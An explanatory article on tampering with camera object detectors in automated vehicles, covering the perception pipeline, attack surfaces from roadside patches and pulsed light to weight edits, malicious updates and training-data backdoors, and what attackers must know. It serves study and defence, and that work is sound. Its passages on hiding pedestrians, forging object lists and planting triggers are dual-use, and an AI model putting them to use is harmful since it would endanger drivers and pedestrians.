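# Tampering with image object detectors in autonomous driving: attack surface, attacker knowledge and likely effects

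## How does a car turn camera images into detected objects?

An automated vehicle's on-board computer uses camera images to list the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, signs and traffic lights around the car. It does this mainly with an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. Other software uses the list to choose a path, steer and brake. An attacker who can make the detector report a nonexistent pedestrian or miss a real one can therefore influence how the car moves without touching its controls. Researchers have studied such attacks on cars, and ways to prevent them, for nearly a decade. The attacks use stickers, projected light, altered image data and corrupted training sets.

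The perception pipeline turns the light that reaches the camera into the list of tracked objects that the planner receives. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) splits it into four stages: sensing, data processing, inference and output.

### One frame, from lens to planner

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead of the car. Light from the pedestrian and the street passes through the camera lens and falls on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Many sensors read the grid row by row (a rolling shutter), so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. Each cell measures brightness behind a single colour filter, so the raw data is a mosaic of single-colour readings that needs processing before it looks like a photograph.

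An image signal processor, usually a block of dedicated hardware, processes the camera's raw output before it reaches the detector. It fills in missing colours, reduces noise, sets the white balance and compresses the wide range of brightness between sunlit sky and shaded road into values that the next stage can use. If two cars have the same detector but differently tuned signal processors, the detector will receive different pixels from the same street. This stage is easy to overlook because most published detectors start from image files that a camera has already processed.

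The detector then receives the image, normally at a reduced size so that the computation finishes in time. This leaves few pixels for distant objects. A person who is 100 pixels tall at 20 metres is about 50 pixels tall at 40 metres, and halving the image's width and height reduces that to 25. The network computes many candidate boxes from the reduced image, often thousands, and nearly all have scores close to zero. A clean-up step then removes the weak candidates and the duplicates.

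The remaining boxes go to the tracker. For each object seen in earlier frames, the tracker predicts a position in the current frame and matches it to the best-fitting box. Designers usually require a new box to appear in several frames before the tracker reports an object, and they let the tracker keep a known object for a few frames without a matching box. A detection error therefore generally has to last several frames before it reaches the planner. At 30 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car moves about 46 centimetres between frames, so it travels a bit over two metres while the tracker waits for five frames.

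Fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies three-dimensional shape. Radar supplies speed and works through rain and fog. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Waymo also treats its detailed street map as an input. Lidar and radar are little use for reading the number on a speed-limit sign, so for signs and lights the car has little except the map to check the camera against.

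Engineers can combine sensor data at different points. Gupta and Passerone distinguish early fusion, which combines raw data, from mid fusion, which combines the features that networks compute from each sensor's data, and late fusion, which combines finished decisions. Mid fusion often uses a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid onto which the network projects camera and lidar features. In this design, detection comes after fusion. Late fusion keeps each sensor's result separate, which makes cross-checking easier, whereas in early or mid fusion a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation. The number of sensors varies widely between vehicles. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle, and eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla.

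At the end of the chain, the planner receives the position, velocity and class of each tracked object. It computes a path as a series of points in space and time, which the car follows by steering, accelerating and braking. In the classical design the planner has no access to the image itself, so if the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, it computes the path as if the kerb were empty.

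### Boxes, scores and overlap

A detector describes a box on a flat image with four numbers, two for position and two for size. Detectors that work in three dimensions return seven: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. Developers usually fix the list of object classes before training, so an object outside the list, such as a sofa on the motorway, has no correct label.

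The confidence score, between 0 and 1, matches the true chance that a detection is correct only if developers have calibrated it. Developers also set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian scored at 0.62 reaches the tracker, while one scored at 0.48 is discarded and, in a simple design, later stages receive no record of the detection. Lowering the threshold enough would keep the second pedestrian but also let through more false detections, which could make the car brake unnecessarily. An attacker who wants to hide a person may only need to make a change that looks small to a human, as long as it pushes the person's score below the threshold.

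Engineers compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000. The detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels off instead, the shared area is 2,000, the union is 6,000 and the IoU is 0.33. Under the common rule that a correct detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5, the first box counts as correct, while the second counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed.

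Detectors tend to return several boxes for one object, and IoU is also used to remove the duplicates. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the best remaining box. For example, a detector might return three pedestrian boxes, each 40 by 100 pixels. The first scores 0.92, the second is 10 pixels to the side of the first and scores 0.85, and the third is 20 pixels to the side of the first and scores 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the second box and keeps the third, which is right if another person is standing half behind the first. With a limit of 0.3, it deletes both, and the person behind is missing from the list. This step is arithmetic on boxes and scores, with no learning, so anyone who can alter the boxes or scores can change which detections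 remain.

Detector designs differ in how they produce boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO computes boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass, which saves time. A transformer detector such as DETR starts with a fixed number of learned slots and outputs either one object or no object for each, so it does not need non-maximum suppression.

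Researchers sum up a detector's accuracy in one figure, mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class. For example, a detector might return three boxes for a scene with three cars, with the highest-scoring box correct, the next wrong and the last correct. Recall rises by a third at the first box, where precision is 1, and by another third at the last, where precision is 2/3. The area is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

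It is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor measure of danger. Missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a child in front of the bumper, and the test images are normally unaltered.

### Who has to notice an error

SAE International's J3016 standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For detection errors, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance. The car may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and notice if the detector misses a cyclist. From Level 3 upward, the technology is automated driving, and the system must monitor the road. A person in a Level 3 car must still take over on request, but this helps only if the system detects a problem and issues the request. A Level 4 system needs no human on standby within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level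 5 system needs none under any conditions.

Driver assistance is a mass product. Mobileye, which supplies processors for it, says it had shipped over 200 million EyeQ chips by 2025. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, where the system is, in Waymo's words, "solely responsible for the driving task". Marketing somewhat blurs the line between the two. The chip company NVIDIA, for example, offers software for "Level 2++", which is not a level in SAE J3016. At any kind of Level 2, the driver must still watch the road. An attentive driver can correct for a missed stop sign but can do much less about sudden braking for a phantom object, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during one second of reaction time.

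### Is there still a separate detector in the car?

The pipeline with a detector in the middle is the textbook design, but several companies have moved away from it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the shift in the research literature. Modular pipelines came first, but a perception error in one affects every later stage. Then came vision-action models, single networks that map sensor data straight to a trajectory or control commands. Vision-language-action models are built on a language model that also takes images, in the hope that it can reason in words about unusual scenes. This reasoning takes time, so some designs pair a slow language model with a fast planner.

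Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), told a computer-vision workshop in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that one large network takes in pixels and other sensor data and produces the car's next action, with no explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road boundaries. One of his reasons was that information is lost between perception and planning when they are separate. Engineers can still prompt the network to output objects, traffic lights and signs, which helps with debugging and training, but only the control output drives the car. His colleague Daniel Kurek, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, calls the same approach "end-to-end pixels-to-actuation".

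Waymo's system still uses explicit objects. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside it to handle rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, which a separate layer then checks. In August 2026 Waymo called vision-language models too slow for real-time control. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Tesla has in the opposite one, and neither company's account includes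 the data an outsider would need to check it.

End-to-end and modular driving systems are probably more alike than the slogans suggest. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, with error signals running back through every part of it. Such a system can still have modules, and Waymo's does. The article also notes that Wayve, a start-up that promotes a single network for the whole driving task, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

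Other companies say openly that they combine modular and end-to-end approaches. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a design that combines separate models for sensing, planning and acting with end-to-end learning. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) uses the same name for an approach between modular and pure end-to-end systems. In the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end stack for the core driving and a classical safety stack in parallel.

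Most of these systems still produce an explicit list of objects. The planner or a safety check may use this list, or it may only help engineers train and debug the network. In the last case, research on fooling detectors applies only in part. Altered pixels can still change what the network computes, but the result is a different steering or braking command rather than a false box that can be counted.

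### Tampering, natural failure and the adversarial example

In the broad sense, tampering is any deliberate change to the scene, the image data, the model or its training data that makes the detector's output wrong. Examples include putting a sticker on a stop sign and manipulating a training set. Many authors define the term more narrowly. Gupta and Passerone, for instance, use it for altered signs and laser interference with lidar, but classify falsified images as spoofing.

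Tampering differs from natural failure in intent. A detector can also go wrong by accident, when low sun washes out a traffic light, snow covers a sign, or a lorry carries a load of traffic lights to a building site. Gupta and Passerone treat weather, light and occlusion as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. They describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the model then classified as 80 km/h. The physics can be much the same in a natural failure, since a shop window could reflect the same patch of light by chance. For a safety engineer, the difference is mainly statistical. Millions of miles of driving give a fair idea of how often glare causes trouble, but they are a weak guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses the place and moment.

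Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues computed such inputs against comparatively simple classifiers. That December, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep image classifier return the wrong class, and that the same altered images often misled other networks too. Random noise of the same strength usually doesn't have this effect, so the attacker has to compute the change using the target model or a similar one. Attacking a detector is different from attacking a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for a single pedestrian, so to hide the pedestrian, the attacker has to push the score of every box below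 the threshold or shift the box far enough out of place that it no longer counts.

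## At which points can an attacker reach the image processing models?

To push a pedestrian's score below the threshold, an attacker has to change the street, the pixels, the network's weights (its learned numbers) or the examples it learned from. Gupta and Passerone sort these points of attack into three attack surfaces. The input surface is everything the sensors and radio links deliver while the car is driving. The model surface is the network's structure, its weights and the software that runs it. The data surface is the images and labels that developers use for training, testing and calibration, and the places where they store them.

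Gupta and Passerone derived this scheme from biometric systems such as fingerprint readers, which also lead from a sensor to a decision and for which security researchers have catalogued 16 attack points. They matched those points to the parts of a car's vision system and arrived at eight kinds of attack. Four change what the detector reports: altering what the sensors pick up (evasion), altering data on its way between components (man-in-the-middle), altering the model's logic, and poisoning its training data. The other four steal data or gather information about the model. These do not change a detection by themselves, but they can make a later attack easier.

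A division into three surfaces is rather coarse for someone who has to protect a particular car. The scheme counts both a sticker on a sign and a device spliced into a camera cable as input attacks, although an attacker can make the sticker with just a printer but needs time alone with the car to install the device. It is more useful to follow the data from the street to the driving computer, and then back to the carmaker's systems.

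### The street in front of the camera

To change the scene, an attacker needs only a place in the camera's view where they can put up a printed patch, alter a sign or project a picture, all without touching the car. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed as low for cameras, medium for lidar, where the attack requires a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar. The change lasts until someone removes it and is visible to every passing car, so one poster can reach more cars than a break-in at one car's computer, although it may not mislead every car's detector.

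An attacker can place the adversarial object away from the thing they want to hide. In AdvRoad, one of the attacks in Gupta and Passerone's survey, Wang and colleagues designed posters that look like ordinary road surface. Camera-based 3D detectors then falsely detected objects where the posters lay. In SABER, Li and colleagues lowered the accuracy of several bird's-eye-view detectors by placing objects in the scene away from the target vehicle. Those detectors apparently rely a good deal on an object's surroundings.

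Some changes are also hard for people to notice. Tsuruoka and colleagues made retroreflective patches that look harmless by day and mislead sign recognition only when headlights strike them at night. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues lit signs with infrared light, which humans cannot see but cameras without an infrared filter register. A road worker would not notice this light, whereas they could see a sticker and peel it off.

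Patterns in a scene can also make a car misjudge distance. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras used to compute a point's distance from the shift in its position between two images. The distance equals the focal length in pixels times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres, a shift of 10 pixels means 30 metres. On a striped surface, neighbouring stripes look alike, so the software can match a stripe with the one next to it. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, this error can increase the shift to 15 pixels and reduce the computed distance to 20 metres.

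Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The detector might still draw a correct box around the vehicle, but the planner would receive the wrong position for it. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The university gives no success rates in its announcement, so the attack's reliability is hard to judge.

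### The lens and the sensor

An attacker who can touch the car could also tamper with the camera itself, either by putting a transparent film over the lens or by scratching the protective glass so that a bright light produces a streak across the image. The effect lasts until someone cleans or replaces the part, and it is limited to that car.

An attacker can use light to interfere with the camera without physical contact. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports that even a fixed laser beam can reduce the accuracy of object recognition and disturb the fusion of camera and lidar data. Some of these beams leave obvious marks that simple image filters can catch, but detecting subtler ones requires checking the image's geometry. Other attacks exploit rolling shutters, which read out an image row by row. A light that flickers quickly enough leaves bright and dark stripes in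 the frame but looks steady to the human eye. In the GhostStripe attack, Guo and colleagues used this effect to put stripes across traffic signs, which the car's software then misread.

An attacker can also use sound. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists an attack called Poltergeist, in which sound waves disturb the motion sensors that a camera uses to stabilise its image. The camera then corrects for movement that did not happen, which blurs the image. These effects stop when the attacker switches off the source, and they reach only cars within range.

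A second type of sensor makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out, because the attacker can target it too. In the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which Gupta and Passerone describe, the attacker places false lidar points in the wedge of space behind a camera's bounding box so that the two sensors appear to agree. Hallyburton and colleagues tested it on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine camera and lidar. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false camera and lidar data to create the same nonexistent object in both, though only in a digital simulation. On a road, the attacker would have to keep both deceptions aligned on a moving car, which is much harder than putting up a poster.

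### The camera's own processing

The image signal processor can turn a brief disturbance into a badly damaged frame. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) studied this for high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. A camera with temporal HDR takes several exposures in quick succession. The short exposures keep detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas, and the processor merges them into one image. The merge works only if the light stays fairly steady from one exposure to the next.

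A pulsed light breaks that condition. When a pulse falls mostly within the long exposure, that exposure records a much brighter scene than the short one. The processor then merges these inconsistent exposures, and the result may be too bright, low in contrast or even far darker than the scene would be without the added light. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera and a bright enough light, but does not need to touch the camera, know how it merges exposures or synchronise the pulses exactly with it.

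Any bright light can dazzle a camera, so Domeke and colleagues compared the pulses with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with random flashing. On a home security camera, 33.7% of frames were at least 80% darker under the pulses than under the steady light. The camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with pulses, and in none of the ten trials with either of the other lights. On an iPhone, half the frames were that much darker than under steady light, and a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing. Several other cameras produced brighter images. On one camera that was not using HDR, 27 to 30% of frames lost at least half their brightness, so merging exposures probably does not explain the whole effect.

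In a more limited test on a car, the researchers placed the light close in front of a parked car with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. The image area containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display showed neither the green path of a clear road nor the red path of a blocked one, both of which had appeared in the comparison trials.

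This is far from showing that a car would miss a pedestrian in traffic. Domeke and colleagues could not observe OpenPilot's internal detections, and they do not claim that detection, fusion or control failed. In their simulations, the effect was strong only at night, at short range and with the light pointing almost directly at the camera. They also simulated a countermeasure that discards any exposure inconsistent with the others before merging. It cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%, but they tested it only on sets of three exposures in which the longest was damaged.

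An attacker with software access has other options at this stage. Domeke and colleagues cite attacks on the processor's parameters and on the step that shrinks the image for the detector. Changed settings could last until someone reinstalls the camera's software, whereas the effect of pulsed light ends when the pulses stop.

Outsiders can hardly check how well a given camera resists these attacks, because manufacturers keep the processing secret. heise online's *Study* reports the same difficulty with thermal cameras. Researchers who found a way to manipulate the measured values alerted some manufacturers and urged them to change their algorithms. Rampazzi, who also worked on the thermal camera study, does not expect to hear whether the manufacturers made the changes.

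### The link to the computer, and why CAN is the wrong cable

The image travels from the camera to the driving computer over a cable. Someone who controls this link can change individual pixels, which is not possible with a sticker. They can also repeat old images or hold back new ones. A delay alone can cause harm in a car that combines camera and lidar data, because boxes from a late camera image no longer line up with current lidar points.

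Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), assumed that an attacker could reach the image processing models over the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic control units. These are the small computers that run functions such as the engine, brakes and infotainment system. Classic CAN messages carry no proof of who sent them, so on this assumption an attacker who has taken over one unit could pose as the camera and send altered images. That weakness in CAN is real, and an abstract in the conference programme for USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) still describes CAN buses in modern vehicles as lacking fundamental security mechanisms.

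Chernikova and colleagues attacked two networks that predict steering from a camera image. On the less robust one, every attack succeeded with a change that averaged about one brightness step out of 255 in each colour value. If an attacker printed such a change on a poster, it would probably disappear in the sensor's noise, so the attack needs some kind of digital route. But the researchers computed their altered images from recorded drives and sent nothing over a real data bus.

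Classic CAN is too slow to carry live camera video. It transmits at most 1 megabit per second, in messages with up to 8 bytes of data. The original images in the study measure 640 by 480 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, one image has 921,600 bytes, or about 7.4 million bits, so it would occupy the whole bus for more than seven seconds even without addresses and checksums. A camera that takes 30 such images per second produces about 221 megabits per second. Compressing each image to a twentieth of its size would still leave about 11 megabits per second. The study's networks use a reduced image of 128 by 128 pixels, but even that would take about 0.4 seconds to send, during which the camera takes 12 frames.

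Current cameras produce far more data than classic CAN can carry. Gupta and Passerone list 8-megapixel cameras for Mobileye's system. At 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, one of these produces 2.9 gigabits per second, about 2,900 times the capacity of classic CAN. Newer versions of CAN are faster but still reach only megabits per second. Carmakers therefore normally connect cameras through dedicated high-speed serial links or, in some designs, automotive Ethernet.

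An attacker who controls an ordinary unit on the CAN bus does not have access to the camera image. They would also have to break into the driving computer or get physical access to the camera's cable. Han Wu and colleagues have demonstrated an interception between a USB camera and a detector. Chernikova and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to compute one altered image for their smaller network and 25 for their larger one, so an attacker on a live link would need either a faster method or a change prepared in advance that works on many images.

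Although the 2019 scenario is implausible for images, a simpler attack over CAN on the detector's output remains possible in some cars. In many driver-assistance systems, the detector runs inside the camera unit, which sends only its results to the rest of the car. Sending twenty objects at 16 bytes each, 20 times per second, takes about 51 kilobits per second, which fits easily on the CAN bus. If a car sends its object list this way without authentication, an attacker could forge the list directly. They would need to know the message format and keep the real messages from contradicting the false ones, but they would not need to know anything about the neural network.

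### The driving computer and its stored weights

The driving computer stores the detector as a file of weights, often tens of millions of numbers, together with the program that runs it and settings such as the confidence threshold. An attacker with privileged access, who can change files or memory on that computer, can replace the whole file with a network they trained themselves, alter a few weights, or change only the settings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would discard the pedestrian detection from the earlier example, which had a score of 0.62.

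Gupta and Passerone call such changes logic corruption. They consider it the most direct danger to safety among the attacks on the model, because it alters decisions while the car is driving and the attacker can tie it to a trigger. Stealing a copy of the model, by contrast, does not affect the car's behaviour.

Very small changes to the weights can ruin a model's accuracy. In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues flipped 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million in an image classifier, and its accuracy on a standard test fell from about 70% to 0.1%. They needed the complete weights to find those bits. A detector that gets nearly everything wrong would soon attract attention, but a replacement network that fails only in the presence of a trigger is much harder to notice.

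A change to the stored file lasts until someone reinstalls or updates the software, while a change in working memory disappears when the computer restarts. Carmakers can protect the file with a digital signature that the computer checks when it starts. The check has to cover the weights as well as the program code, and it doesn't prevent changes in memory after the file has loaded.

An attacker may be able to reach the same stored software in several ways. In an example from the USENIX programme, Casagrande and colleagues installed malicious software on the battery controllers of two Xiaomi e-scooters through a physical debug port, over Bluetooth, and remotely through a malicious app on the owner's phone. Xiaomi has since addressed the flaws. A scooter is a much simpler vehicle, and nobody can infer from it how well a robotaxi's computer is protected. A break-in usually affects one car, but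 an attacker can repeat it across the fleet if it works remotely and the other cars run the same software.

An attacker can also compromise the hardware before it is installed in the car. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) considers hardware Trojans, small malicious changes to the physical components of sensing systems. They stay dormant until a certain condition occurs and then alter the sensor's output, so conventional tests are likely to miss them. The attacker needs access to the supply chain, for example at a chip or camera supplier. The change lasts as long as the part stays in the car, and it could affect every vehicle with parts from the same batch.

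### The update server

A carmaker's update server sends new software, including new detectors, to large numbers of cars. An attacker who gets a manipulated detector into an official update would reach these cars without having to be near them.

If the cars accept only files with a valid digital signature, an attacker who has broken into the server still needs the signing key, or has to insert the altered weights before the carmaker signs them, for example on the systems where engineers prepare a release. Weights altered before signing would pass every car's check, because the signature confirms only that the file came from the carmaker and that nobody changed it afterwards, not that the detector works as intended.

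A malicious update stays in effect until the carmaker discovers it and distributes a correction. In his keynote abstract in the USENIX programme, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity says that the industry needs to cut the time it takes to deploy software updates from months to hours. A carmaker could restore an older version faster than it could develop a new one, but it would need to know which version is clean. That might be difficult if the manipulation happened during training.

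### Training data and labels

Developers train a detector on images in which people or software have marked the objects. Each image's label lists a box and a class for every object. An attacker can tamper with this label in more ways than with a classifier's label, which is a single class. They can change an object's class, delete a box, move one to the side or add one around an empty patch of road.

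Deleting an object's box from the training annotations teaches the detector to ignore that object. When the detector returns a box where the annotations have none, the training process counts it as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to lower its score. If an attacker deletes the boxes of all pedestrians who wear a certain pattern, training lowers the scores of exactly those pedestrians, and after enough examples the network treats the pattern as a sign of background. Conversely, if the attacker inserts the pattern into pictures of empty road and adds a pedestrian box there each time, the network learns to report a pedestrian wherever the pattern appears.

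The result is a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Without the trigger the detector behaves normally, so its mAP on ordinary test images barely changes and developers get no warning from it. In poisoning without a backdoor, the corrupted data makes the detector worse in general or at detecting particular objects, with no trigger needed.

Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the clean data and Δ the samples the attacker adds or alters. The size of Δ must not exceed a budget ε, and D′ must stay similar enough to D to pass the developers' checks. Within these limits, the attacker tries to maximize the trained model's errors, either overall or on chosen inputs. Making the model worse overall generally requires access to a lot of data, while an attack on chosen inputs can succeed with a few samples.

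Poisoning a detector's training data can involve changing only a small share of the labels. In a training set of 100,000 images with ten objects each, an attacker who adds a trigger to 1,000 images and deletes one bounding box from each changes 1% of the images but only 0.1% of the boxes. Human labellers also miss objects sometimes, so a missing box does not immediately look like sabotage. Whether poisoning 1% of the images is enough depends on the detector, the trigger and the rest of the data.

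In *BadDet*, a study from 2022, Shih-Han Chan and colleagues tested four such backdoors on the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. One trigger made the detector report an object that was not there, and another made it miss a real object. A third changed the class of a nearby object, and the fourth changed the class of every object in the image. The backdoor survived when the researchers trained the manipulated detectors further on clean data. Developers often adapt a network that someone else has trained to their own images, so they could inherit a backdoor even if all their own images are clean. The tests used standard image collections, so they don't show how well a trigger would work when seen through a moving car's camera. *SoK* also lists backdoor attacks on lidar detectors.

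An attacker could tamper with the training data by working at a labelling company, breaking into a data store or manipulating a public data set. They might also place a pattern in the street and hope that a carmaker's vehicles record it for training, but would have little control over the labels. Systems that learn to drive directly from recorded trips depend less on bounding boxes, so an attacker would probably have to falsify the recorded steering and braking or influence which trips the developers select.

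A backdoor reaches every car that receives the detector and stays until developers find it or train a new network without the corrupted data and weights. But to use it against a particular car, the attacker still has to bring the trigger into that car's view.

### The attack surface at a glance

Gupta and Passerone regard the input surface as the most exposed in practice, because an attacker can work there with cheap objects and needs no access to the computer or the training data. This judgement about effort is plausible, but it does not show how often real attacks happen. According to Weimerskirch's abstract in the USENIX programme, confirmed security incidents with vehicles are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning (changing a car's control software, usually to get more power from the engine). People therefore already modify stored vehicle software outside the laboratory, though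 for reasons unrelated to object detection.

| Point of attack | Access needed | What the attacker can change | How long the change lasts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A spot in the camera's view | Signs, surfaces, lighting, apparent objects and distances | Until someone removes the object or the projection ends | Every passing car with a susceptible system |
| Lens and sensor | Line of sight or close range; physical contact for films and scratches | Glare, stripes, blur, streaks | While the source is active; until cleaning or repair for physical changes | Cars within range; one car for physical changes |
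| Camera's own processing | Line of sight for pulsed light; privileged access for settings | Brightness and contrast of the finished image; processing parameters | While the light is pulsing; until reinstallation for settings | Cars within range; one car for settings |
| Link from camera to computer | Physical access to the cable or control of a connected device | Individual pixels, order and timing of images | While the attacker controls the link | Usually one car |
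| Computer and stored weights | Privileged access to the driving computer | Weights, thresholds, program code | Until restart for changes in memory; until reinstallation or update for changed files | One car, or more if a remote break-in is repeatable |
| Update server | Access to the release systems or the signing key | The entire detector and its software | Until the carmaker distributes a clean version | All cars that install the update |
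| Training data and labels | Write access to images, labels or pre-trained weights | What the detector learns, including hidden triggers | Until developers find the fault and retrain from clean data and weights | All cars with the resulting detector; a backdoor also needs its trigger in view |

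## What must the attacker know about the model, and how could they learn it?

An attacker who puts up a roadside poster does not have to touch the car, but needs an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern confined to one area and computed to mislead a model. To compute one, the attacker needs a copy of the detector, a way to query it, or a different model that makes similar mistakes. Other attacks, such as disturbing the camera with pulsed light or forging the object list, need no knowledge of the network.

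### The parts of the knowledge

An attacker gains the most from knowing the model's weights together with its architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers. With both, an attacker can run the detector on their own computer and calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would lower a pedestrian's score. An attacker who knows only the architecture cannot do this, but can use it to choose what kind of model to train as a stand-in. Knowing the training data also helps in building a stand-in, because networks trained on the same images tend to learn similar things.

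The attacker also benefits from knowing how the car resizes the image before it reaches the network. Suppose a patch covers 30 by 30 pixels in the camera image. If the car halves the image's width and height, the detector receives the patch at 15 by 15 pixels. If the car reduces them to a third, the detector receives the patch at 10 by 10, less than half as many pixels, and fine detail in the pattern disappears.

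The confidence threshold, the tracker and the fusion logic, which process the network's output, also affect whether an attack works. A patch that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.45 hides the person if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.4. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to push the score lower to be safe. If the tracker keeps a known object for five frames without a matching box, hiding the pedestrian for three frames achieves nothing. If a lidar detection is enough to keep the pedestrian on the system's list of objects, fooling the camera may not matter. Finally, the attacker needs to know about any defences, such as a filter that looks for patches and blacks them out.

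Researchers usually sort attackers into three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. The grey-box level is vague because it covers attackers who know only the architecture as well as those who know everything except the weights. The table shows what each level typically includes.

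| Part of the knowledge | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Often | No |
| Weights | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Training data | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Preprocessing | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Confidence threshold | Usually | Sometimes | No, but outputs may reveal it |
| Tracker and fusion logic | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| Defences | Depends on the study | Depends on the study | Usually not |

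A "white-box" attacker usually has complete knowledge of the detector or another image model, but not of the whole car. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), which describes a camouflage pattern for vehicles, the attacker has white-box access to the perception model but knows nothing about tracking, prediction or planning. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who has the parameters of the model that processes camera images, but no access to the other sensors, the control software or the hand-written rules. A high success rate in a white-box study therefore may not show whether the car would have done anything wrong.

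*Dynamic Deception* (2026) grades an attacker's knowledge of the model separately from their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker on the system has the source code, hardware specifications, models and simulators of the whole vehicle, while a black-box attacker sees only what goes into the sensors and how the car steers, brakes and accelerates. An attacker can therefore have white-box access to the detector but only black-box access to the car.

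### Published models and purchased cars

The easiest way to learn about the model is to download it. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of an attacker who learns that a car uses an open-source model and gets its weights from a public repository. An attacker can also study OpenPilot's public code without buying a comma 3X. Most carmakers do not publish their production weights, but they describe their systems in talks and articles. An attacker can use Tesla's and Waymo's descriptions of their own designs to work out roughly what kind of network to imitate. A carmaker that adapts a public pre-trained network to its own images shares part of its model with everyone else who uses that network.

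If the model is not public, the attacker can try to recover it from a car. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) justifies its white-box assumption by supposing that the attacker buys or rents the target vehicle and reverse-engineers its perception module, working out how it functions from the finished product. This would take considerable effort.

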